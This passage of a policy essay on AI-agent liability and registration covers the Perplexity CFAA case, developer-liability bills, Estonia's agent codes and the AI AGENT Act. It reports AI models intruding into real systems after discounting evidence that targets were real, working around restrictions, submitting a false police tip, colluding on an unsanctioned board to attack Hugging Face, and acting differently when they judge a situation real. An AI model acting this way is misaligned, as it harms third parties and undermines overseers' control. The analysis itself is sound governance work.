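The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for browsing with an AI assistant.

The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal. Chesney's order no longer stands, but a court could still adopt her view of permission in a case where the developer's own machines visit the site.

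Perplexity's concealment of the assistant was central to Amazon's complaint but made little difference to the result. If the user is the visitor, disguising the assistant does not make its access any less authorized. In the Ninth Circuit, the CFAA therefore gives developers of browser agents like Comet little reason to identify them.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, thinks the court was right because users operate the tool. That position is convincing when a customer asks for one kettle and watches the assistant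 find it, but weaker when someone tells an agent to buy whatever the household needs for the next six months, because Perplexity's servers would then make nearly all the choices. The court limited its decision to the facts before it, so a case involving a more autonomous agent might have a different result.

Where an agent runs could also affect who is held responsible. ChatGPT Agent runs on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, so websites receive its requests from OpenAI's machines. A court could more easily find that OpenAI had accessed those sites than if the agent ran on the user's computer. Developers now have a legal reason to run agents on their customers' computers, which may leave the customers legally exposed. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's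 users. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 September to rehear Amazon's case against Perplexity. The case returned to the district court, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If that statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, the accusation concerns the fact that the August ruling depended on.

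Contract law has helped a site owner in this position before. Ropes & Gray note that LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from collecting public profiles, but later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction because hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, so concealment may matter more in a contract claim. But the customers accepted those conditions, and Amazon would have to show that the conditions bind Perplexity too.

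Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store the same weekend, without waiting for a court. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. It could evidently recognise Muse anyway, but a small shop would have more trouble doing so.

### When the developer runs the agent and did not intend the harm

The agents that traded test answers on the German wiki were not following a customer's instructions, so the argument that freed Perplexity would not help OpenAI. But the CFAA may not cover OpenAI's case either, because it punishes *intentional* access and OpenAI apparently didn't intend its agents to go there. If an agent is only a tool, and nobody meant it to enter a site, the main law against hacking may not apply to anyone.

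Wikipedia's rule is clearer because OpenAI would have to repair the damage regardless of its intent. In practice, the wiki's operator repaired it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. The models' behaviour and Anthropic's mistake both contributed to the break-ins, and Anthropic was responsible for both as developer and operator.

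Responsibility is harder to divide when an organisation other than the developer runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute was the operator in its July test, which led to an attack on a real software project. It had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic, which had developed the model, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A victim would have had a plausible claim against either organisation.

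#### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report also covers other unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

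The tip went to spam, so it probably did little harm. The police still called the two months it took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the tip had named a real person and reached a detective, officers could have questioned an innocent suspect in that time.

The police could hardly have prevented this with the methods that suit a wiki, because a tip line needs to accept anonymous messages and identity checks would scare off witnesses. The message probably gave no sign of its source, so the police depended on Anthropic to search its logs. For sites like this one, the developer has to find such incidents and report them quickly, because nobody else can.

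#### Suits, investigations and promises

In November, California's Attorney General filed suit over alleged intrusions by OpenAI's agents. He seeks penalties, an injunction and abatement, a remedy that courts often use against a public nuisance. The injunction and abatement are meant to prevent further harm, so the state may not have to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusions. By early December the case was less than three weeks old.

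The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases where a company misled its customers about safeguards, but it is a less obvious fit for those involving a wiki or a police department that was never a customer.

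The companies have also made changes themselves. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the immediate cause of such incidents there but doesn't affect agents that customers run. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it would set rules for disclosing misalignment. Both companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A company could therefore take two months to report another false tip and still say it had kept its promise.

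### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would cover cases that laws requiring proof of intent miss. The owner of the German wiki, for instance, would no longer have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to use the site.

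Supporters of developer liability argue mainly from incentives. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), which promotes a separate proposal, argues that strict liability would push developers to make models safe before release. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, which would help a wiki owner who can't inspect a developer's training methods or test set-up. The developer can also spread the cost over millions of customers, while the victim may be a single volunteer.

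The institute's bill would also void contracts that make somebody else cover a frontier developer's liability. Otherwise a developer could pass the cost to small businesses through its terms of use.

The clause also has several problems, starting with the word "unintended". An action may be unintended by the developer, the operator or both. An operator who wanted to smear somebody could give an agent a hostile personality and vague instructions, then say he never meant it to publish anything. If his denial were enough to make the developer liable instead, operators would have a reason not to supervise their agents.

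A developer also can't monitor or stop a model that people have downloaded and changed. Fear of lawsuits could make companies search their logs less carefully. The public learned about the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic reported it, and a company that expects a claim after each report may avoid looking for incidents. A duty to report incidents, with a penalty for hiding them, would reduce that risk.

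Developer liability is easiest to justify when the developer runs the agent itself, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests. When someone else runs it, shared liability seems fairer. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) would let victims recover damages from developers, distributors and deployers together, with each one's share based on its contribution to the harm.

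Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let a deployer ask to leave a lawsuit if the developer is solvent and within the court's reach, unless the deployer is independently liable, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. A developer that runs its own system also counts as a deployer under the bill text from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to help outsiders bring claims against AI developers.

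None of these proposals helps a victim who can't find out which model was involved. The operator in the matplotlib case used several models, so Shambaugh might have needed the operator's logs to work out which developer to sue.

### What a site owner can do

Most site owners will never sue anyone, but they need to stop the disruption and decide whether to let the agent back. Suppose the local-history wiki finds that Shelfmark, which is licensed only to correct spelling, has moved 70 pages between categories.

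| Step | What the site does | Whether it needs an identified operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Blocks the account or refuses its signed requests | No |
| Preserve logs | Copies the edits, times, network addresses and signatures | No |
| Notify | Tells the operator, and anyone whose work the agent damaged | Only to reach the operator |
| Repair | Restores the pages | Only if the operator is to do the work or pay for it |
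| Revoke | Withdraws the licence | It needs an identity that lasts, but a pseudonym will do |
| Hear an appeal | Lets the operator explain and ask to return | Yes, and the operator must prove control of the agent |

Stopping the agent comes first because it may still be editing. If it uses hundreds of accounts, the site can make all pages read-only for an hour instead of blocking each account. A block should leave the operator one way to write to the moderators.

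The site should save its logs before it repairs anything, because deleting a page may also delete the evidence of who wrote it. Times should be exact and include a time zone, because a company that runs thousands of agents can search its records for a network address at 02:14 UTC, but not easily for one on "Tuesday night".

The wiki can write directly to Ines Moller about Shelfmark. If it didn't know who she was, it could send the same details to the company that owns the network address, and to the likely developer if it can infer one from the logs. Either may be able to stop the agent without revealing a customer's name.

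At two minutes a page, restoring 70 pages takes about two hours and twenty minutes. Under Wikipedia's rule, Moller is responsible for that work. A volunteer may still prefer to do it, because some people will have edited the pages since then, and undoing everything at once could erase their changes.

The wiki then withdraws Shelfmark's licence. If Moller had no standing on the site, she could return under a new name the next day, so revocation works best against operators with a reputation to lose. To claim money, the wiki would also need her legal name and an address for court papers, which is hardly worthwhile for 70 misplaced pages but might be for an attack on a named person.

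Moller should make the appeal rather than Shelfmark. The editors can ask her what instruction she changed and why she didn't notice the result. If she says only that the agent misunderstood her, they have no reason to expect better next time. If her software now rejects any change to a category, whatever the model produces, they could let Shelfmark back for another fifty trial edits.

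## Registering or licensing agents by law

A wiki that withdraws Shelfmark's licence can't stop Ines Moller from taking the agent to another site, and it has her name only because she gave it. A government could keep a register that works across sites, or ban agents from acting without a licence. Most proposals so far are for registers. Some politicians use the word "licence", but hardly anyone has proposed a true one.

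### Voluntary registers

Hadfield and colleagues point out that their voluntary register could start without a new law. Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*, supports a registry built around the proposed web ending ".agent". The registry would require outside audits of "public" agents, much as the US securities regulator does for public companies.

One weakness of such lists is that agents can take as many names as they like. The agents on the German wiki used about 3,700 names. A draft posted with the IETF would tie each identity in its upper tiers to a separate piece of hardware that the manufacturer vouches for, so 3,700 identities would need 3,700 devices. Another tier accepts software alone, so a site would have to check an agent's tier as well as its name.

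Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania, wants to attract operators with legal protection. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration gives the agent a defined legal status and the operator legal protections, with limited liability as the main incentive.
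- Full registration also requires a surety bond (a guarantee that money will be available for claims) and an agreed method of settling disputes.

The bond could help someone like Scott Shambaugh, whom an anonymous operator's agent attacked, because he could claim against the money without first finding the operator. But the bond would exist only if the operator had registered, and a man running a private experiment probably wouldn't have. Limited liability also leaves victims to bear any loss above the limit. Operators in the middle tier would apparently get limited liability without posting a bond, which is reasonable only for agents that can't do much damage.

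Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and thinks the scheme could then sustain itself without a government mandate. That is plausible for agents that trade, because their business partners may require insurance, but an agent that edits a wiki for free has no business partner to require it.

### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia has come closest to a state register of agents. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced plans to give agents identification codes. He wanted them to have "limited, controllable, and auditable authorizations", such as permission to view data or to spend up to a fixed sum, according to Gizmodo's *Estonia Is Giving AI Agents ‘Personal Identification Codes’*. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that Estonians can already delegate authority online using their digital identities, and that the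 plan would extend this system to agents. This is a more modest aim than the legal rights for bots that some headlines reported.

Estonia's plan then became narrower. An earlier version let companies and individuals register several agents each. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) describes the October draft, under which only individuals could register, with one agent each, until the government has assessed how the system works. A shared register would link each "agent code" to a person, so that authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. Experts still warned that the system could create security risks and miss its goals.

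The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). It would amend the Public Information Act, and parliament still has to vote on such a bill.

Like the OpenID Foundation's proposal, the code would let a site's records distinguish a person from her agent. But it only identifies the agent and its owner, so a tax office or bank would have to enforce any limit on what the agent may do. A single code also can't distinguish between one person's agents, and the first version leaves out companies, which probably run most of the agents that deal with the public on a large scale.

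### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed US proposal would make registration a condition of access to large platforms. *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), a discussion draft released on 29 June, would let people appoint an AI agent to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The agent could manage a user's purchases, posts, interactions and account settings on the same terms as the user.

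**Who registers.** Any company that operates or offers such agents, and any person who runs one only for herself, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used a platform's interface. If Moller wanted Shelfmark to manage her account on a large marketplace, she would take on the same duties as a company with a million customers, including showing the user the agent's records on request. She wouldn't have to register for Shelfmark to edit the local-history wiki, because the wiki is far too small.

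The FTC could let providers register by self-attestation, which means declaring that they meet the terms. The FTC, or a certification body that it recognises, would then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent may operate during that time. If it may, the public would rely on the provider's word for up to six months; otherwise, a start-up could wait that long for its first customer. In its one-page summary, *AI AGENT Act*, Senator Mark Warner's office calls the list a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", a description that self-attestation alone wouldn't justify.

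Platforms would have to maintain interfaces for registered agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. They could limit heavy use or charge for it, in proportion to its cost and risk. They could also set security standards, but a platform that refused an agent for failing to meet them would have to explain why, report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

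These rights matter because platforms have reasons other than security to exclude agents. Under them, Amazon, for example, could no longer reserve its shop for its own assistant.

**Duties to the user.** An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and use it only for the service the user asked for, never for advertising or profiling;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid foreseeable harm to the user;
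- never benefit itself at the user's expense;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of what it does;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express permission, and only if the other agent accepts the same duties.

Users could not waive these duties. Software can't be fined, so the draft makes the provider responsible for taking reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply.

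All these duties protect the person who appointed the agent, so a loyal agent could satisfy every one of them while flooding a forum with its user's opinions. A platform could refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, but this ground for refusal would not cover a polite agent that only wastes other people's time.

**Losing registration.** The FTC could deregister a provider if it or its agents break the duties. Because deregistration affects the whole company, the FTC might hesitate to use it against a provider with millions of customers over one agent's faults. Platforms would be allowed, but not required, to refuse an unregistered provider's agents, so deregistration would not automatically keep those agents off platforms.

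Fines could be a stronger threat, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. At the current maximum of roughly $53,000 per violation, an error affecting 1,000 users could in theory lead to $53 million in fines.

The bill may also let agents avoid registration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it provides a separate interface for agents but does not address agents that control the user's own browser. Since the Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity, the federal hacking law doesn't block such agents from Amazon's store in the western states. A company will register only if the official interface is better than browser access.

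**Status.** Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. Like the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, it will lapse when this Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

Even with more sponsors, the bill may require technology that doesn't exist yet. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did something, and that such a record may be necessary to show that an agent was secretly serving a platform. The draft requires only records of actions, which ordinary software can keep, but these may not show whether an agent recommended an expensive kettle to serve a platform or by mistake. Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to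 run a register. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the President may dismiss the heads of such agencies, so a president could press the FTC to deregister a company he disliked.

### Compulsory registers

A compulsory register works only if somebody checks it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes that commercial customers do so. Her scheme covers the most advanced AI models, but much of it could apply to agents. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that bought the model or its services would face penalties if they didn't check its registration, as employers do if they don't check a worker's right to work.

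If the law barred customers from using unregistered models, suspending a model's registration would require them to stop using it. An equivalent rule for agents could require banks and shops to verify an agent's registration before dealing with it. The rule would not bind volunteer forums unless the law gave their moderators the same duty, which few volunteers would accept.

China already requires registration of algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this is close to a licence. But the checks focus on a chatbot's possible output to users, so they are weak evidence that a state can examine how agents behave on other people's websites.

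*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes registering companies rather than counting agents. People would own an "A-corp", AI agents would run it, and victims could sue it under its own name. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), proposes making registration mandatory in high-stakes areas such as finance and healthcare. The government would record the owners and issue the company a digital key that its agents could use to prove they belonged to it.

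Under this scheme the company would owe the money whether one agent or forty copies had caused the harm. But an owner could put a hundred dollars into an A-corp and let it run up far larger debts. Hadfield and colleagues raise a similar worry about using legal personhood to evade liability. A-corps would need minimum capital or a bond like Werbach's before strangers could safely deal with them.

Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" on 29 May. Arbel and his co-authors object that the bill would make such a company liable for its agents but includes no register, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not find out which company to sue. Delaware is considering an "artificial intelligence company", which an article in Fortune (2026) defends as a way to define who can be held responsible and sued for damages.

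### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would direct NIST, the US standards institute, to write standards and guidelines for finding, verifying, monitoring and shutting down agents on the networks of companies and government agencies. It would not create a licence for agents, although Gottheimer said that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

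That would help a hospital discover that an employee had installed an agent, which is a real problem. It wouldn't require the agent's operator to pass an examination, and it wouldn't give a website the right to refuse an unlicensed agent.

| Proposal | Who or what goes on the list | Check before listing | What being listed gives | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werbach's three tiers | Agents | A bond at the top tier | Legal protection | Academic proposal |
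| Estonia's code | One agent per individual | Link to a person | Recognition by online services | Cabinet approved a bill in November |
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents, including people who run their own | Self-attestation, then an evaluation within 180 days | Access to large platforms | In a Senate committee |
| A-corp | Companies that agents run | Disclosure of owners | The right to operate in high-stakes areas | Academic proposal |
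| Hadfield's model register | The most advanced models | Disclosure, with no test to pass | The right to sell to businesses | Academic proposal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | None | None | None | Introduced in the House |

### The argument for a licence

A licence would go further than any proposal in the table, by forbidding an agent to act online until somebody had examined and approved it. The nearest working example is Wikipedia's approval of individual bot tasks, which covers only Wikipedia. The argument for a national version has four premises:

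1. Agents can cause harm quickly and widely.
2. Liability fails when nobody knows who the operator is.
3. An examination in advance predicts how an agent will behave.
4. The authorities can keep unlicensed agents out.

A register would do almost as well as licensing, for less money, if examinations don't predict how agents behave. Licensing would also burden only honest applicants if unlicensed agents can still get access.

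#### Fast and wide harm

The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that agents can do harm quickly and widely. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack. A court case takes far longer than such an attack, so compensation alone is a poor safeguard.

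Many mistakes by agents are easy to reverse. Volunteers can restore a wiki page in two minutes, but a bank may never recover a payment, and a smear can stay in search results for years. The speed of agents therefore justifies requiring advance permission for those that move money, run medical systems or write about named people to a large audience. It hardly justifies requiring permission for an agent that corrects spelling, because a rate limit can contain its mistakes.

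#### Unknown operators

Arbel and his co-authors call identity the "bottleneck" of governance, because every theory about who should be liable for an agent's harm depends on knowing whose agent it was. The attack on Shambaugh supports their view, since he had a clear grievance but nobody to bring it against.

This is a good argument for registering agents, but not for examining them first. A number plate can identify a car whether or not its driver has passed a test. Knowing the operator's name is also not always enough, because the operator may have no money. A bond or compulsory insurance would address that better than an examination.

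Arbel and his co-authors go further and argue that the law should sanction the agent itself by taking away its money and computing power. They reason that an agent needs these resources whatever its goals are, so the threat of losing them should make it careful about which other agents it trusts. The idea is untested. It might work for an agent that runs a business for years, but it would probably have no effect on one that exists for a few minutes to answer one question.

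#### Whether an examination predicts conduct

An examiner can read a fixed-task bot's rule, but has to judge an agent by running many trials and counting the failures.

If an agent completes 300 trial tasks without a serious failure, the examiner can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 tasks. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could still fail almost ten times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 clean trials. At fifteen minutes to check each one, that is 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's full-time work.

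The result would apply only while real tasks resembled those in the trial, and a new model or a sentence added to the instructions could invalidate it. The model may also behave differently depending on whether it classifies the situation as real, which may have contributed to the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests.

Examining the controls around the model is more promising. An examiner can check that the software caps the agent's speed, refuses actions outside a fixed list, keeps logs and stops the agent when the operator presses a button. These controls behave the same way every time, so a single test reveals much more about them than about a model. Moller's filter that rejects any change to a category is one such control.

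*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person, and having software check each action against machine-readable rules as the agent takes it. Checking actions this way reduces the need to predict what an agent will do. It works well for a spending limit but less well for a duty to treat someone fairly, which is hard to turn into a rule that software can apply.

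#### Keeping unlicensed agents out

Since 2021, the US has used its Robocall Mitigation Database to try to exclude unregistered phone companies. A call passes from one phone company to the next, and each must refuse calls that come directly from a company missing from the database. To be listed, a company must certify what it does to prevent illegal automated calls.

Getting on the list was easy, and some companies uploaded blank or irrelevant documents. In December 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the database, ordered more than 2,400 companies to correct or justify their filings. The FCC took nearly four years to carry out its first mass removal, which came in August 2025 and covered over 1,200 companies.

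The database's effect on calls is hard to judge. YouMail, a company that blocks robocalls, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, but that total includes lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted sales calls fell by more than half over the same period, but the FCC was also introducing caller authentication then, so the drop can't be attributed to the database alone.

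Registered companies can still let bad calls through. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls, was an established company, and the FCC alleged that it had vouched for their false caller number at the highest level of confidence. A registered agent provider could similarly sign requests for customers it hasn't checked.

The database can exclude anyone only because almost every call has to go through a phone company that knows who passed it the call. Drones don't have to go through a checkpoint like this before they fly. The US requires most owners to register their drones, which helps the police trace a recovered drone but doesn't stop an unregistered one from taking off.

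Agents fall between these cases. An agent that buys things needs a bank or card company, and most capable agents need a model developer or a cloud host, so these businesses could check for a licence much as phone companies check the database. A person who runs a downloaded model at home and lets it post on a forum avoids nearly all of these businesses. The forum could require signed proof of registration from every declared agent, but an agent posing as a human would not declare itself.

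A licence would also have missed the worst cases of 2026, because OpenAI had no reason to seek permission for test agents that it thought it had isolated. Senator Mark Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would address such accidents more directly by requiring a secure testing environment for the most advanced models before release (Warner's office, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

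### Objections, and how far the replies go

If 100,000 people registered their own agents and each evaluation took two hours, the evaluations would take about 110 full-time examiners a year. Under the AI AGENT Act, private certification bodies could share the work, and a certificate would create a presumption that the provider complied. The bill would bar bodies that get most of their revenue from any single provider or platform. But a body could still earn all of its revenue from the providers it certifies, and it would lose business if it failed many of them. Exempting people who run an agent only for themselves, unless the agent makes payments, would save most of the cost.

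**Capture by large firms.** Examinations favour companies with lawyers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended a licensing agency for powerful models to a Senate committee in 2023, which made some smaller developers suspicious. The register in Warner's bill would partly address this problem by requiring the biggest platforms to admit small companies' agents. Access would still depend on security standards that each platform would write for itself. The FTC would have to hear appeals quickly, because a start-up can run out of money while it waits.

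A register could deter whistleblowers and critics who rely on anonymity, even under Hadfield and colleagues' proposal that only the registry know their names. Warner's draft does not specify whether the FTC's list would be public. A rule that required registration only for payments and access to accounts would protect most people who publish anonymously, because publishing often involves neither.

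Agents cross borders without anyone noticing, and an American company's test agents ended up on a German wiki. Michal hopes that Estonia's system could become an international standard, but nobody abroad has to recognise its codes yet. Hadfield's scheme would work better for commerce, because a foreign developer that wanted business customers in a country would have to register there. But it would give a government no power over a foreign operator who sells nothing, and a free forum would still have to deal with that operator's agent by itself.
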